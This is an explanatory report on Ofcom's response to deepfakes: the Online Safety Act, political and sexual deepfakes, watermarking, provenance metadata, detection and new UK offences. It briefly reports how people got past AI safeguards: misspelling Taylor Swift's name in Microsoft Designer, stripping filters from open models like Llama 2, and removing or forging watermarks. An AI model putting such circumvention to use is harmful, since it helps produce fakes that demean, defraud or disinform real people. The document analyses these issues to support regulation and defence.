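# Gill Whitehead and Ofcom's approach to deepfakes and AI-generated harmful content

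## Gill Whitehead, the Online Safety Act and Ofcom's 2024 findings on deepfakes

Gill Whitehead, a former Google executive, led online safety at Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, from April 2023 until shortly before October 2024. During that period Ofcom was preparing to enforce the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and of content harmful to children. On 23 July 2024 Ofcom published *Deepfake Defences*, a discussion paper on deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images or video that misrepresent a person or thing. The paper describes the harm deepfakes do and what technology firms could do about it. It names no individual author, and Whitehead's own remarks appeared separately.

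### Whitehead's career and remarks

Whitehead began her career as an economist at the Bank of England, then worked at Deloitte and held data and technology posts at BBC Worldwide and Channel 4. She joined Google in 2016 and ran specialist teams in data science and measurement for its UK business. After a master's degree at the Oxford Internet Institute, she became the first chief executive of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which Ofcom and the UK's competition, financial conduct and data protection regulators coordinate their digital work. When Ofcom (2022) announced her appointment, Parliament had not yet passed the online safety bill, so her job was to build a new regulatory regime.

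Whitehead left Ofcom before it issued its first final codes under the Online Safety Act in December 2024. Oxford Internet Institute's *Gill Whitehead* dates her visiting policy fellowship there from October 2024. FOSI's *Gill Whitehead*, a page from the Family Online Safety Institute, describes her as having just left Ofcom and still chairing an international network of online safety regulators. Lindsey Fussell replaced her as interim director. Ofcom (2024) named Oliver Griffiths as the permanent successor on 5 December, and he took over in March 2025, according to FOSI's *Oliver Griffiths*.

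Whitehead's four-sentence statement on deepfakes appears in Ofcom's *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024), the news page that accompanied the paper. She said that illegal deepfakes "can have devastating consequences, and are often targeted at women". Ofcom was working fast, she said, to consult on how platforms should comply with their new duties, including guidance on protecting women and girls. She added that platforms that failed in those duties "when the time comes" would face a broad range of enforcement powers. She addressed only illegal deepfakes, and she spoke of enforcement in the future tense because no duty under the Act yet applied.

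Advanced Television's *Research* (2024) presented most of Whitehead's statement as Ofcom's own text and attributed to her the paragraphs that follow it, on risk assessments, draft codes and AI developers. Ofcom's page puts the speaker's name below the quotation, as does the 2022 notice of her appointment. The later paragraphs, including the appeal to AI developers to make their technology safer, are therefore Ofcom's words rather than hers.

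Whitehead signed little else at Ofcom that bears on AI. The closest is Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers*, which she wrote during the UK riots of August 2024 and which Desmarais (2024) reported for Euronews. She warned services that people might use their platforms to stir up hatred and violence, and told them to act before the new duties took effect. She included "certain instances of disinformation" among the possible illegal content and did not mention AI. The word "certain" is accurate because most disinformation is legal in Britain, which matters a good deal for political deepfakes.

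### What counts as a deepfake

Ofcom defines a deepfake as content that is generated or manipulated with AI and that misrepresents someone or something. The AI requirement excludes what Ofcom calls cheapfakes, such as a video of the US politician Nancy Pelosi slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words. A deepfake need not show a real person, or any person, so a fake photograph of a battlefield qualifies. It also doesn't have to fool anybody. Ofcom concedes in a footnote that a sexual deepfake of a woman standing for office can damage her even when viewers know it is false. The definition is therefore consistent only if "misrepresent" means to depict falsely, whatever the audience believes.

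Ofcom then sorts harmful deepfakes by purpose:

- Deepfakes that **demean** humiliate or abuse the person shown. The sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread across social media are an example.
- Deepfakes that **defraud** deceive people for gain. One, on Facebook, appeared to show the consumer champion Martin Lewis promoting an Elon Musk investment that did not exist.
- Deepfakes that **disinform** aim to sway opinion across a large group. Hours before Slovakia voted in 2023, social media users shared a fake recording of the politician Michal Šimečka discussing how to rig the election.

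Deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform cause harm in different ways. A demeaning deepfake may harm its victim even if no one else sees it, since the threat to publish can be enough, and the victim may always fear that it will resurface. A fraudulent one usually either deceives its target or fails, though an old clip can still deceive new victims. Disinformation has to reach many people, and much of it loses its effect once the election is over. A remedy for one kind can therefore be useless for another. Proof that a clip is fake will help someone about to invest their savings, but it does very little for a woman whose face is on a pornographic video.

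Ofcom calls its three categories of deepfake simplistic, and they do overlap. Sexual deepfakes of women journalists demean the women and may also discourage critical reporting. A blackmailer who demands money not to publish a fake nude both demeans and defrauds the victim. The categories also describe motives, whereas platforms' duties mostly depend on criminal offences, so a deepfake can fit one of the categories without breaking any law.

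### What the Act makes services do

The Act covers three types of service, which the law firm Taylor Wessing lists in *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*: user-to-user services, such as social networks, where people can encounter what others post or share; search services; and services that carry pornography.

A user-to-user or search service must first assess how likely its users are to encounter illegal content and how much harm could follow. If children are likely to use the service, it must do the same for content harmful to children. It must then take proportionate steps against the risks it has found. The heaviest duty is to try to prevent users from encountering priority illegal content, which is content that amounts to an offence listed in the Act. Services must also remove any illegal content, priority or not, swiftly once they know about it, and give users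 a workable way to report it.

In Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), Fussell told providers that the Online Safety Act applies to AI-generated material shared by users exactly as it does to human-made material, so a deepfake used for fraud counts as fraud.

Ofcom checks whether a service has adequate systems, a point it repeated in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding civil unrest in Belfast* (2026). It does not rule on individual posts or order platforms to delete them, so someone who finds a deepfake of herself online has to take it up with the platform.

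Ofcom's Codes of Practice set out recommended measures for meeting the general duties. A service that adopts these measures counts as complying, but it may use other means if they are as effective. The draft codes under consideration in July 2024 dealt with deepfakes mainly through measures for illegal content in general. Ofcom proposed clearer rules for verified accounts, so that users could tell a celebrity from an impersonator. It also proposed testing whether changes to recommendation algorithms would expose people to more illegal content. Other proposals included trained and properly staffed moderation teams and a dedicated channel for trusted organisations to report fraud.

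The discussion paper has much less authority than a code. In it, Ofcom states that the paper is not formal guidance, does not recommend or require specific actions, and may not represent the regulator's concluded position. Commentators who write that Ofcom "called for" watermarking or "told" platforms to detect deepfakes in July 2024 therefore overstate the paper's force.

Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its global annual turnover for breaching the duties themselves, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Ofcom issues new draft guidance under the Online Safety Act*. Ofcom can also seek business disruption measures, which are court orders that make payment firms, advertisers or internet providers stop dealing with a service.

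Ofcom could not enforce any of these duties against a platform hosting illegal deepfakes until March 2025, nearly eight months after Whitehead's warning about enforcement. According to Lazarus (2026), Ofcom published its final decisions on illegal content in December 2024 and those on protecting children in April 2025. Services had until mid-March 2025 to finish their first illegal content risk assessments, and the duties to act on illegal content took effect that month. The children's safety duties followed in July 2025.

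Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, reports that supporters of the Act think Ofcom is timid, while critics think the Act leads platforms to remove too much. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, defended writing codes before enforcing them when he appeared before MPs in October 2026. He argued that until a code exists, the regulator has nothing to measure a platform's response against and cannot move to enforcement (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Smith, a lawyer who is critical of the Act, largely accepts this. He thinks Ofcom was always likely to need years to write and consult on the dozens of statutory documents Parliament asked for.

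### Why model developers mostly escape

The Act's definitions depend on whether a service lets users encounter one another's content or search more than one website or database. A company that trains an image model and lets each customer use it alone may meet neither condition, however harmful the images are.

According to Fussell's letter, the Act covers a chatbot if people can share its output with other users of the service, if users can build their own chatbots and offer them to others, or if it searches the live web. A tool that can generate pornography must have highly effective age checks. The law firm RPC explains in *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* that the Act does not cover chatbots that deal with users one to one, do not search and cannot make pornography. A fake video of a politician can therefore be made in an unregulated app and come under the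 Act only when its maker posts it on a social network.

In 2024, Ofcom wrote that progress against deepfakes would be hard without intervention at the point where developers design, fine-tune and release their models. It urged developers to act voluntarily by attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red teaming), delaying or cancelling a release when the tests go badly, filtering both prompts and outputs, removing problematic material from training data, and suspending users who break the rules.

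Ofcom's evidence suggests that binding duties on developers would not have solved the problem either. A filter cannot easily distinguish satire from a smear, because the difference depends on how the user intends to use the picture. Users got past the safeguards in Microsoft's Designer tool by misspelling Taylor Swift's name. People who download an open model can often remove its safeguards entirely, as some did with Meta's Llama 2. These limits on what developers can achieve do not mean that they should have no duty to try to prevent misuse.

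By 2026, ministers acknowledged that the Online Safety Act applied unevenly to generative AI. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) proposed a power to bring unregulated AI services within the Act. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law at the end of April, and Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* reports that the government was expected to use its new powers to amend the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation. The power imposes no duties until the government makes regulations under it.

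### Political deepfakes and the limits of the law

The Act has no general category of harmful falsehood for adults. A fake clip of a politician triggers the illegal content duties only if it amounts to an offence, and many such clips do not. Fake clips of candidates appeared during the July 2024 general election, while Ofcom was preparing its paper. One fake recording had the Labour candidate Wes Streeting insulting his colleague Diane Abbott, and a deepfake of another candidate, Luke Akehurst, showed him disparaging his own constituents. Good Law Project's *Ofcom must revise rules on political deepfakes* (2024) had complained five weeks before polling day that Ofcom's draft advice to platforms was not ready for political deepfakes.

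One offence that might apply to an election deepfake is false communications, under section 179 of the Act. A minister told the Lords in May 2024 that it seemed to be the relevant offence, though he could not say so for sure (Parallel Parliament, 2024). His caution was reasonable, because the sender must know that the information is false and must intend it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience. Somebody who fakes a candidate's voice to turn voters against her may not intend to harm the listeners in this way, and damage to her electoral prospects is not obviously psychological or physical harm. Parliament also did not put this offence on the priority list when it passed the Act, so platforms had to remove such content once they knew of it but had no duty to keep users from seeing it.

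The UK government's *Final Statement of Strategic Priorities for Online Safety* lists foreign interference among the illegal content that platforms must proactively find and remove. The offence requires a link to a foreign power, however, which a platform can seldom establish from a video. Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, acknowledged that this high threshold makes enforcement difficult, in letters summarised in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Correspondence with Ofcom relating to disinformation* (2026). She promised stronger codes later in 2026. Other offences cover clips that stir up racial hatred, threaten someone, or put a politician into a sexual scene.

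The case of George Freeman shows how the law treats ordinary political deepfakes. In October 2025 a video falsely showed Freeman, a Conservative MP, defecting to Reform UK. He reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who decided that it did not meet the legal test for a crime. Mortimer (2026), in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*, concludes that only sexualised deepfakes of politicians would be likely to break the law under the Act. Given the offences above, that is slightly too broad, but it is close to what has happened in practice. A politician can sue for defamation, at some expense, if the person behind an anonymous account can be found. The Labour MP Emily Darlington said in PoliticsHome's *MPs racing tackle AI deepfakes ahead next elections* that the Electoral Commission, which oversees elections, has no real remit online, and that the Online Safety Act does not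 cover elections.

The gap was still open at the start of December 2026. Peers debating the Representation of the People Bill had called for a ban on AI fakes of politicians, and Mortimer reports that the government refused because there is no reliable way to tell what is real online. This is a better argument against making platforms find every fake than against creating an offence, because a court can also hear from the person depicted. Freeman, for example, knew without detection software that he had not defected and could have testified to that.

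The Electoral Commission has meanwhile begun to act without new law. In *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, Ball (2026) reports on a pilot from the May 2026 local elections, described by the Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan. An AI system checked about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of them seriously misleading and referred them to platforms or the police. The low number is only limited reassurance, because it excludes any fakes the system missed and local elections are a modest target. The Commission wants to warn candidates within three hours of a fake appearing, which is about the time Rangarajan thinks a clip needs to go viral. A warning lets a candidate issue a denial, but the platform still decides whether to remove the fake.

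### The June 2024 poll

Ofcom published survey results alongside its paper. In June 2024 pollsters interviewed 2,000 people aged 16 and over across the UK and 1,000 children aged 8 to 15 in Great Britain. In the older group, 43% said they had seen at least one deepfake online in the previous six months, as did 50% of the children. Only 9% of the older group were confident they could identify one, compared with 20% of the children.

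The headline numbers are statistically sound, with a margin of error of roughly two points on the 43% and three on the 50%, but they measure what people believe they have seen. If nine in ten people lack confidence in their ability to recognise a deepfake, their reports of seeing them cannot be very reliable. The error could run in either direction, because people overlook convincing fakes and may also mistake crude edits or genuine footage for AI. The 9% figure also measures confidence, not skill. Ofcom is careful about this in the paper, where it writes that respondents "believed" they had encountered a deepfake, but less so in the headline bullet of its news release, where it writes that they say they have seen one.

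The deepfakes people see are also not always harmful. Children reported funny or satirical deepfakes most often (58%), well ahead of scam adverts (32%). Among respondents aged 16 and over who thought they had seen a deepfake, 49% said it involved a politician or a political event, a category that could include both forged confessions and obvious jokes.

Ofcom's figures on who appears in sexual deepfakes need the most care because they rest on only 151 people. Of the adults who thought they had seen any deepfake, 14% said they had seen a sexual one. Within that group, 64% said it showed a celebrity or public figure, 15% someone they knew, 17% someone who seemed to be under 18, and 6% themselves. The 17% is about 26 respondents, with a margin of error of about six points either way, and the 6% is about nine. The base of 151 is also slightly puzzling. If 43% of 2,000 adults thought they had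 seen a deepfake, that is 860 people, and 14% of 860 is about 120. Perhaps Ofcom weighted the percentages and left the 151 as a raw count. The breakdown shows that some people report seeing sexual deepfakes of themselves or of apparent children, but the sample is too small to estimate how many.

According to Ofcom, none of the major platforms published figures specifically on deepfakes, so the available evidence came from surveys and outside research, much of it from campaign groups and companies that sell detection or identity checks.

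### The work Ofcom promised

Ofcom ended the paper with its plans for the following year. It would examine how deepfakes help fraudsters, to inform a code on fraudulent advertising, and how they contribute to online abuse of women, to inform its guidance on protecting women and girls. It would look for measures against synthetic child sexual abuse material. It promised to share its findings on red teaming, and published a paper on the subject the same day. It would keep tracking people's experiences of deepfakes and views on generative AI, and support media literacy research, with a three-year strategy due in the autumn. It also planned to study hash matching and forensic detection more closely, and said that such measures might enter a future code. It would keep working with the government to identify gaps in the law on deepfakes and generative AI.

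## Watermarks, provenance data, labels and detection

Ofcom's plan to look again at forensic detection followed from a chapter of *Deepfake Defences* on what technology firms can do about deepfakes. Ofcom sorts the measures into four routes, which differ in who acts and when.

| Route | Who acts | When | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Model developers | Before a deepfake exists | Cleaning training data, filtering prompts and outputs, red teaming |
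| Embed | Model developers and online platforms | When someone makes, edits or uploads content | Watermarks, provenance metadata, AI labels |
| Detect | Online platforms | After someone has shared it | Forensic tools, hash matching, user reports |
| Enforce | Model developers, platforms and sites that host models | When someone breaks a service's rules | Removing or demoting content, suspending accounts |

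Embedding and detection both show only that AI made or altered the content. Ofcom expects embedding to work better against deepfakes that defraud or disinform than against those that demean, because this information can help people a deepfake might deceive but does little for a person it humiliates. A moderator may not need it to deal with a fake sexual video either, since a platform that bans sexual images shared without consent has to remove real ones too. At most, a watermark might help trace the tool that made the video, if the tool's maker had added one.

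### Safeguards, platform rules and open models

Stopping a deepfake from being made takes less work than looking for it afterwards. Developers can remove sexual images from the training data, which makes a model worse at producing them. They can also remove pictures of public figures. A prompt filter refuses a request before the model runs. An output filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it, usually with a classifier, software that sorts content into categories. Developers use red teaming to find out which requests their filters should refuse. Filters work best on sexual content and open attempts at fraud.

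All of this depends on the developer keeping control of the model, which it loses once it publishes the files, as Meta did with Llama 2. People who download a model can delete its filters. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further on material of their choice, to put back what the developer left out. One researcher fine-tuned an open language model on posts from the message board 4chan, and bots using it then posted more than 15,000 messages there in a day. Clean training data is probably a more lasting safeguard than a filter, since the user has to find the missing material and pay for the extra training, but it only makes misuse harder.

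Enforcement is also limited once a model has been downloaded. OpenAI could close the account of a developer whose bot impersonated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips because the developer was using OpenAI's own service. Nobody can suspend the user of a downloaded model, and its publisher seldom knows who is breaking the licence. Sites that host models for download can at least restrict access to the worst ones.

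Platforms have more control over what people post, but their rules aren't always sensible. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, criticised a policy that covered only videos that made people appear to say things they hadn't said. Meta then widened the policy. Ofcom found that firms had disclosed little about how they enforced their rules on synthetic media.

### How a watermark is written and read

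An invisible watermarking system has three parts, according to *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission. An embedder makes slight changes to the content, a secret key determines where and how, and a detector uses the same key or a related one to look for the changes. In a picture, the changes are shifts in pixel values too small for people to see.

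Google DeepMind's SynthID adds a watermark to an image after it has been generated. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the two neural networks it uses. The encoder produces a nearly identical image containing the watermark, and the decoder estimates whether an image contains it. The decoder can also recover a short message, such as a code for the model that made the image. Because the encoder works on any image, Google can use it with all its image models, and by October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

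Watermark detection is statistical. Suppose the mark is a string of 32 bits. In an unmarked picture, each decoded bit has an even chance of matching, so all 32 will match in about one picture in 4.3 billion. But cropping and compression spoil some of the bits in marked pictures, so a detector that required a perfect match would miss many of them. If it accepts at least 27 matches, it can tolerate five spoiled bits, but it will wrongly identify about one unmarked picture in 17,700 as marked. A longer string would allow more tolerance but alter the picture more. Gowal and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between quality, robustness and payload.

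Other methods add the watermark while the model is making the picture. Diffusion models, a common kind of image generator, start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. A method called Tree-Ring imposes a pattern of concentric rings on a mathematical transform of that starting noise. The detector runs the process backwards to estimate the noise, then looks for the rings. According to Fritz, Tree-Ring makes the pictures worse and less varied, and is open to attack because a neural network can easily learn the pattern.

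Meta's Stable Signature instead alters the last stage of the generator so that every picture contains the same string of bits. Open models often add their watermark in a separate piece of code that anyone can delete, and Stable Signature is an attempt to fix this by removing the need for that code. However, other developers told Ofcom that it can reduce image quality, and a person with access to the right component of the generator can still remove the mark.

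Cropping, compressing or re-saving a picture can also damage its watermark, even when nobody means to hide anything. A determined attacker can do more, such as having a second AI model redraw the picture, and Fritz finds it hard to imagine a watermark that would always survive this. Someone who can forge a watermark could also add it to a genuine photograph to make it look AI-generated. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and try to make the main attacks difficult. In their tests, SynthID-O, the version for outside partners, beat the other methods that add a mark to a finished picture on both image quality and resistance to common edits.

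### How C2PA seals a file's history

C2PA, the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record to an image file without changing the picture. When someone generates an image with a participating tool, the software calculates a hash, a short string that comes out differently if anyone changes the image. It writes the hash into a record called a manifest, along with details such as the AI model's name and the time, and signs the manifest with a private key that only the signer, such as the tool's maker, holds. A platform that receives the image recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It also checks the signature with the signer's public key and looks the signer up on a list of trusted names.

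If the user edits the image in Photoshop, the old hash no longer matches. Photoshop therefore adds a second manifest with a new hash, a description of the edit and a new signature. Each further edit adds another manifest, forming a chain that can go back to the AI model or, for a real photograph, the camera. Canon, Nikon, OpenAI, TikTok and Meta have joined the scheme. A program that doesn't support C2PA breaks the chain, because it either leaves a manifest that no longer matches the image or removes the manifest.

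Forging a signature is practically impossible if signers guard their keys, but a deceiver can easily delete the manifest, and many people lose it by accident. Many platforms strip metadata on upload to protect privacy or save space. Fritz reports that a C2PA record often exceeds 10 kilobytes and is sometimes larger than the media file itself. A valid signature also proves only who sealed the record, since the standard doesn't require anyone to check that the statements inside are true. Under the specification, a signature can remain valid after the issuer has revoked the signer's certificate.

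It makes sense to use both watermarks and metadata, because a watermark can survive when metadata is lost and metadata can hold more detail. Neither helps if a toolmaker doesn't add them, and the makers of nudification tools have good reason not to. Some ordinary image generators may not add them either. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) set out to examine how widely developers used such measures in practice, which was unclear.

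The absence of a mark therefore does not show whether a picture is genuine or fake. Ofcom worries that people will take it as evidence of fakery. If viewers come to expect provenance data, they may doubt real footage that lacks it, and someone filmed behaving badly can dismiss the recording as a deepfake. Researchers call this the liar's dividend.

### What triggers a label

Most viewers will never inspect a manifest or run a decoder, so these systems matter to them only if they produce a visible label. According to RPC's *UK government publishes research briefing into labelling of GenAI content*, platforms decide what to label by reading the provenance metadata in the file, running their own detection software, or asking the uploader to disclose the use of AI. Disclosure depends on the uploader's honesty. Metadata works only if the developer wrote it in a form that the platform looks for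 and it is still in the file.

Wiggin's *Deepfakes*, a law firm's summary of Ofcom's later work, describes context annotations as notes that users or trusted organisations add to controversial or sensitive content. Viewers can learn from such a note that a claim is wrong, but not from an AI label, because many AI images are harmless and many misleading images involve no AI.

In 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tested labelling by putting 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. All five platforms had promised to label synthetic content, but they correctly labelled 169 of the posts, about a third. Indicator did not try to deceive the platforms, and people who do try presumably avoid labels more often.

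The audit's author repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* calls the results inconsistent and often underwhelming. They also show that labelling can work when AI developers and platforms cooperate. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* points out that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models. But Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. IPTC, which maintains widely used standards for photo metadata, explains that Meta AI records the origin of its images in a standard IPTC field called Digital Source Type. The other platforms probably didn't read that field or didn't act on it. This lack of coordination is much easier to fix than a broken watermark.

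### Forensic detection and false alarms

Forensic tools look for traces that AI leaves even when nobody has added a mark. To build a classifier, developers train a neural network to tell real images from AI images, using a large set of each. The network picks up regularities that people can't see, such as patterns of noise or the way neighbouring pixels vary together. It gives each new image a score, and the operator sets the threshold for flagging. Generators leave different traces, so some classifiers can also identify the model that probably made an image. Other tools look for physical signs. One tracks faint changes of colour in a face, which reveal blood flow in a real person, and another looks for abnormal lip movements.

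A classifier learns to recognise the traces left by the generators in its training data, and a newer generator may not leave the same ones. One forensic expert told Ofcom that a detection technique lasts two to five years before it needs replacing. Editing can also make detection less reliable. The human rights group Witness found that cropping a file or lowering its resolution often caused detection tools to give the wrong answer.

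Even an accurate classifier can raise a lot of false alarms. In 2024 Ofcom cited one that OpenAI had built to recognise images from its Dall-E 3 model. It caught 98% of them and wrongly flagged 0.5% of images that involved no AI. Suppose users upload a million images, of which 1% come from Dall-E 3 and the rest involve no AI. The classifier flags 9,800 of the 10,000 Dall-E 3 images, but it also flags 4,950 of the other 990,000, so about one flag in three is wrong. If only 0.1% of the images come from Dall-E 3, it flags 980 images correctly and 4,995 wrongly, so about five flags in six are wrong.

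Dall-E 3 is an old model now, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector of rare content. The false alarm rate matters most. Gowal and colleagues compared watermark detectors at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which would cut the 4,950 false alarms in the first example to 990.

An AI-generated image is a deepfake only if it misrepresents something, so correctly flagging an image as AI-generated doesn't show that it is a deepfake. Ofcom thinks a person often has to make that judgement. This makes detection expensive for small platforms, and it may lead other platforms to protect public figures before ordinary people.

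Detectors have mostly done poorly in later tests. Indicator reported in January 2025 that deepfake image detectors had failed a basic test, although one of the seven tools it tried that August stood out. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found six and fooled five of them.

People aren't a reliable substitute for technical measures. The consumer group Which? showed 514 adults a mixture of real and deepfake videos, and seven in ten failed to sort them all correctly, according to The Independent's *Warning issued over deepfake ads* (2026). Hello Rayo's *Realistic deepfakes leave people at the ‘mercy of scammers’* reports that experts at Kingston University didn't get them all right either. A perfect score is a strict standard, since someone who misses one clip in ten still has useful judgement, though a fraudster may need only one convincing clip.

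Fritz nevertheless considers forensic detection essential, because people who mean harm will not mark their work. He recommends combining several signals, including checks for a watermark or credentials, because wrongly labelling a genuine video as fake also causes harm.

### Ofcom's follow-up paper of July 2025

Ofcom returned to the subject on 11 July 2025, months after Whitehead had left, with *Deepfake Defences 2*. The paper covers watermarks, provenance metadata, AI labels and context annotations, which Ofcom calls attribution measures. Ofcom's researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed experts, and surveyed and interviewed users of online platforms. They also ran three technical evaluations of watermarking tools that anyone can download.

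Ofcom's *How can tech firms help users spot deepfakes?* (2025), the news page that accompanied the paper, reports that basic edits could often remove the watermarks. Ofcom tested open tools, so the result may not apply to a closed system such as SynthID. It is still a problem for small developers, who are more likely to use a free tool than to build their own.

In the survey, 85% of adults supported AI labels on online platforms, but only 34% had ever seen one. Most adults therefore supported labels without any experience of how they look or how often they are wrong. Some may also have scrolled past labels without noticing them, which would be another problem.

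One of Ofcom's eight conclusions is that attribution measures are fragile, and three others concern users. Ofcom concluded that these measures can help people think more critically about what they see, if platforms introduce them carefully and test them properly. In 2024 it had said only that whether they did this needed more research. Ofcom also concluded that platforms should not leave users to spot deepfakes alone, and Wiggin adds that platforms should use the same tools to inform their moderation. Ofcom's third conclusion about users is that platforms have to balance simplicity against detail, since too much information overwhelms people and too little confuses them.

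It is harder to keep labels both short and informative because Ofcom also wants them to cover partly synthetic content and show how someone used AI, not just whether they did. An "AI" label on a holiday photograph edited to remove a lamp-post would be accurate but quite misleading. A label explaining the edit would be fairer, but fewer people would read it.

The remaining conclusions are that common standards would make the measures more effective and more widely used, that firms should combine them with classifiers and reporting systems, and that the technology is changing too fast for sweeping claims. The case for common standards is strong, given how many Meta AI images other platforms missed the following spring.

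Like the 2024 paper, this one was not binding. A parliamentary committee asked for compulsory watermarks and labels on AI-generated media on the day the paper was published (Figueiredo, 2025, *UK platforms face call from lawmakers for expanded misinformation duties*).

The government moved slowly on labelling. In March 2026 it said it would consider requiring labels on AI content, according to Reuters' *UK to examine labelling AI content among wider copyright reforms* (2026). In a written answer that June, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan promised a taskforce to propose best practice on labelling.

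The European Union, China and India have already legislated in this area, according to Verfassungsblog (2026). Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. According to Reed Smith's *AI transparency in the UK and EU*, the draft code that accompanied this duty treated no single technique as sufficient and typically called for both metadata and an invisible watermark. The Online Safety Act does not regulate most of the providers covered by the EU duty.

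## Sexual deepfakes made without consent

Labelling a sexual deepfake does little for the woman it depicts, so the law deals with who makes these deepfakes, who shares them and how quickly platforms remove them. In July 2024 nobody knew how many existed, and most of the striking figures Ofcom collected for *Deepfake Defences* came from advocacy groups or companies with products to sell.

The campaign group My Image My Choice counted 276,149 sexual deepfake videos on the most popular deepfake sites in 2023. The videos had about 4.2 billion views in total, and users had uploaded more of them that year than in all earlier years combined. Home Security Heroes, an online security company, estimated that the total number of deepfake videos rose by 550% between 2019 and 2023, that 98% of them were sexual, and that 99% of the sexual ones targeted women. Sensity, which sells detection tools, reported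 in 2020 that people had used bots on the messaging app Telegram to make more than 100,000 fake nudes.

Ofcom warned against drawing definitive conclusions from so little evidence. Researchers define deepfakes differently, and they mostly count files rather than the people who see them. The 98% figure also depends on where the company looked, since a public pornography site is much easier to search than a private chat group. Ofcom concluded only that sexual images made without consent seemed to be one of the most common kinds of deepfake online, and that women were overwhelmingly the targets. That conclusion seems safe because most of Ofcom's sources support it, even though none is very strong.

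In a 2023 survey by Internet Matters, which advises families on online safety, one in ten children aged 13 to 16 had appeared in fake nude images or videos or knew someone who had. Far fewer than one in ten may have been victims, because a whole year group can know about a single case. Ofcom also pointed to cases in Britain, the United States and Spain in which children had made fake nudes of one another.

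### The trade in fake nudes

Ofcom attributed the apparent growth in sexual deepfakes partly to better AI and partly to what it called a deepfake economy. In 2023 NBC News found a seller who would make a five-minute deepfake for $65, and 404 Media later found another advertising deepfakes on X for $10. People could also make their own with one of more than 95 nudification apps. Apple removed three from its App Store after campaigners and journalists complained. My Image My Choice believed more than 40 websites existed to host the results. One of the most popular reportedly had 17 million visitors a month, some of whom arrived through search engines. Forums on such sites carried instruction manuals and job adverts.

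Ofcom had no direct power over what these tools made. It noted in a news release of 12 January 2026 that it had fined an AI nudification site for lacking robust age checks. If the site had installed those checks, adults could have kept using it to make fake nude images from photographs of other people.

### Sharing, creating and supplying

When Ofcom published its paper, it was already an offence in England and Wales to share, or threaten to share, an intimate image of someone without consent, including an AI-generated image. Making a fake nude of an adult and keeping it was still legal. Parliament outlawed this in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and ministers set the starting date in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 then banned supplying tools for making such images.

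| Offence | In force | Priority offence under the Online Safety Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to | By July 2024 | Yes |
| Creating a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | 6 February 2026 | Ministers announced in January 2026 that it would become one |
| Requesting such an image | 6 February 2026 | Ministers announced in January 2026 that it would become one |
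| Making or supplying a nudification tool | 29 June 2026 | Section 99 does not add it to the list |

Someone who creates or requests an image has a defence if they reasonably believed that the person shown had consented. Prosecutors must bring a case within six months of having enough evidence and within three years of the offence. A court can take away the phone or computer on which a convicted person holds an image they created.

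For the supply offence, prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for use in creating fake intimate images. That should be easy with an app that advertises undressing people, and much harder with a general image generator that some customers misuse. A developer has a defence if it can prove it took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. The offence covers acts committed abroad by UK nationals and UK companies, so it may not cover a foreign developer working overseas.

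Platforms must reduce the risk that people will use their services to commit a priority offence, as well as keep the resulting content away from users. If creating a fake nude were a priority offence, a social network with its own image generator would have to make the generator hard to misuse, whether or not anybody posted the picture. Hanson and Levitt still described making it one as an intention in their letter of February 2026.

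### Removal within 48 hours

Section 100 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, also in force since 29 June 2026, puts a time limit on the general duty to remove illegal content swiftly. A platform must have proportionate systems designed to take down a reported intimate image as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours. The same limit applies to any copies the platform identifies. Search services have a matching duty to stop people finding the image.

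The 48-hour deadline applies only if the woman in the picture, or someone acting for her, reports the image. If anyone else reports it, the platform must still act swiftly. The woman or her representative must declare that the image is intimate and was shared without consent, identify it, and leave contact details. The platform can set the deadline aside if it considers that the image doesn't qualify or that the person reporting it isn't the woman or her representative. The duty concerns the platform's systems, so one late removal is not automatically a breach.

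In September 2026 Ofcom promised to consult by the end of the year on adding the 48-hour rule to its codes, so the duty began before any code covered it. By the reasoning Ofcom's chair gave MPs in October, this will make the duty difficult to enforce for some time.

Two other sections of the Act concern copies that remain after an image is removed. Section 103, in force since the same day, provides for a register of intimate images, and the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* names the Revenge Porn Helpline as one body that could keep it. Section 102 will let courts order offenders to delete their copies, but it has no start date yet.

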